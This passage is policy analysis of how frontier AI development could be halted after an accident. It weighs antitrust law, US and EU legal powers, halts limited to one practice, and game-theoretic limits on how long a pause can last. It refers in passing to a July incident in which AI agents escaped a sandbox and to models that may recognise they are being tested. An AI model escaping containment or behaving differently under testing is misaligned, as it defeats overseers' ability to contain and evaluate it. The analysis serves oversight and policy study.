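The opposite worry is that a shared halt would benefit the leading companies too much. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules aimed at developers with large legal teams let those developers write the rules and shut out everyone else. He adds that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Amodei's plan earlier in the year did call for protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but did not specify them.

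Anthropic's framework from the same time would at least spare start-ups until they grew large. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it covers only companies that train a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

A halt's effect on competition depends on where it sets the limit. The injunction the nonprofits want would bar each company from exceeding its own best current model. That would freeze the ranking, so the company in fifth place could never catch up with the leader. Pachocki's limit would be the same for every company, and those below it could keep improving until they reached it, which would shrink the leader's advantage.

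Other critics fear that the companies would capture the regulator. In an essay quoted by Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project say that case-by-case regulation could become "safety-washing", in which companies carry on dangerously with official approval. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a policy group, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but says that Anthropic has backed only one federal bill. That bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only when they posed an imminent catastrophic danger. Amodei now says that federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed. Whether Anthropic lobbies for a bill that does this will be a better test of that position than Amodei's essay.

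A halt under American law would not apply to Chinese developers, whose models Amodei thinks are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. Nor would it reach people who have already downloaded open-weight models, since they can run and retrain their copies and nobody can recall them. If the accident exposed a flaw in a common training method, a Chinese developer using that method would have the same flaw but would not have to stop.

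A few months' halt would still leave much of that lead, and the lead might last longer than it looks. In Gan's model, a rival six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. When the leader stops, the rival gains less from those ideas as it gets closer, and it needs 12 months to catch up. The 81% comes from a calibrated scenario and has not been measured, but it suggests that halting the leader would also slow followers in other countries.

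Gan also finds a case in which slowing only the leading country is harmful. If a foreign rival is racing, a lag before the leader can use new models for research reduces the leader's own chance of catastrophe but raises the world's. This lag, which is much like Amodei's waiting period, causes most of its delay late in the process, when the rival can catch up using very capable models of its own. Amodei would combine the waiting period with export controls on chips, which could help by slowing the rival's research.

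### Who could order a halt

No American law plainly lets the federal government stop frontier training. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project considers whether to begin with domestic rules before a treaty on "pacing" AI, meaning controlling when developers in a country reach a given level of capability. It claims that the government could already require pacing "with essentially no further preparation". A reader replied below the post that no law allows this. The group may be right that a halt would be practical, since there are few frontier developers and their data centres are hard to hide, but the reader seems closer to right about the law. A president could try to stretch emergency powers written for other purposes, but the companies would have good grounds to sue.

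Courts can stop companies, and the nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices to accuse the developers of creating a public nuisance. A judge would need evidence about each of the five developers to stop them all, the kind of evidence Judge Feldman found missing for the other rigs in the Gulf. Florida's request is easier to support because it concerns one company with a known accident. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, asking a court to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. A court could order that, but it would struggle to decide when OpenAI had complied.

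European law allows action against one provider at a time. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model on the European market, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so this power would be hard to use against a training run or an escape like the one in July.

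Without a law, the companies would have to agree among themselves, and antitrust law makes that difficult. On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. According to the Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the main evidence is that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all publicly agreed with Amodei's first essay on the day he published it. The plaintiffs argue that a slower race makes their subscriptions less valuable. They accept that any company may slow down by itself, but object to rivals deciding together to do so.

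The evidence of an actual agreement looks thin. Praising an essay is not the same as promising to follow it, and Google's releases that autumn do not look like restraint. The legal principle behind the suit is much stronger. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that the society could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to a joint halt might end up making a similar argument.

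Amodei had anticipated the problem, and wrote in his September essay that it would help if the government mediated such talks "or at least enabled" them. Congress could grant an antitrust exemption. The main objection is that companies could also use it to coordinate on prices or release dates. A narrow exemption could let them share incident reports and agree on what evidence a developer needs to restart, while barring any discussion of prices or products. The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, objects to leaving safety to "private self-serving agreements" at all. An order from a regulator would need no exemption, because companies obeying it would not be colluding.

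A law granting any new power would have to pass a Congress in which Democrats had just made large gains, and get past a president who opposes broad limits. Until then, the main shared tool is the voluntary White House Accord.

### Stopping one practice everywhere

A middle course would stop only the practice implicated in the accident, at every developer, and let each developer resume it after showing that it had fixed the problem. After the July break-in, the halt might have covered running agents with live internet access and no monitoring. Developers could have continued pretraining, serving customers, and doing research that did not need those agents.

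Halting only the practice costs a developer less than halting its whole training programme, which changes the result of the rule. If the narrower halt costs $500 million a month instead of $3 billion, and *r* and *L* are unchanged, the break-even *q* falls from 30% to 5%. The sandbox mistake, with a *q* of 10%, did not justify stopping a rival's whole training programme, but it does justify stopping the practice. The narrower halt must remove at least half of the danger, though, or it would save less than the $500 million a month it costs.

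Developers could resume at different times, depending on the evidence about each one's systems. If a rival that may share the sandbox mistake runs a search that would catch the fault 80% of the time and finds nothing, the chance that it has the fault (*q*) falls from 10% to about 2%, and it can resume. A search that would catch the fault just over half the time would also be enough to let the rival resume.

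A flaw in the training method is harder to rule out. If *q* starts at 60%, a search with the same 80% chance of catching the flaw lowers it only to about 23%. The rival could resume any other training that regulators had stopped, but not training that uses this method. To get *q* below 5%, the search would need about a 97% chance of catching the flaw. No one has shown that a test can be this reliable for a model that may recognise it is being tested, so a developer would probably have to change the method before resuming that training.

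Westover and Sheffield's objection is most serious here. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. If they are right, no developer could produce good evidence for a restart, and a regulator would either let every developer restart on the basis of weak tests or let none restart. This seems too pessimistic about faults in sandboxes and monitoring, because outside testers can attack a sandbox and see whether it holds. But they may well be right about the goals a model has learned, so the middle course suits accidents caused by sandbox or monitoring faults much better than those caused by a model's goals.

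Whoever orders a halt also has to define the practice it covers. Every frontier developer uses reinforcement learning, so a halt on all of it would be close to an industry-wide halt. If the halt covered only one exact setup, companies could change a detail and carry on. The FDA was able to define its 2003 halt because "retroviruses in blood stem cells" described a mechanism that scientists already understood. A regulator would need a similar account of an AI accident within days or weeks, and OpenAI took about six weeks to publish its report on the July break-in.

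### How long a halt can last

During a long halt, developers or countries keep acquiring chips even if they are not training with them. In Gan's example of an agreement between two rival countries, computing power doubles every six months, but the possible speed of research doubles only every year because research has diminishing returns. The models stay frozen at the same level, but the longer the halt lasts, the faster a country that secretly broke the agreement could advance.

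The agreement holds only while each side has time to notice cheating and respond. In Gan's example, the country behind would need 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months after two years. As the time to respond shrinks, the two countries need more monitoring, until it costs more than either side gains from cooperating. That happens when the catch-up time drops below 6.89 months, at month 18.9 of the pause. By then the cheater would have about nine times as many chips as at the start and could do research about three times as fast.

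Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the first day. Doing safety research during the pause and letting each other verify it also extends cooperation, to month 25.5. Gan stresses that his figures describe a scenario and are not estimates, and he assumes how much each country values staying in control, so the direction of the effect is more believable than the dates. Plan A's five-year pause would be more than three times as long as the agreement in his main example.

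A halt among companies in one country would face similar pressure, since those companies are also only a few months apart, though a regulator could inspect their data centres more easily than a foreign government could. A halt of a few months on one practice would probably end before the pressure mattered much. The pressure matters more for a halt with no restart condition, which can last for years, as the pause on virus research did.

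Finke found that none of the arms control and environmental treaties he surveyed set conditions for ending once they had achieved their purpose. He recommends that a halt begin with a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. A country could leave early in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. A fixed period is easy to verify, but Finke warns that developers who expect a halt to end on a known date can prepare for a burst of training. If they buy chips during the halt, the agreement also becomes harder to keep.
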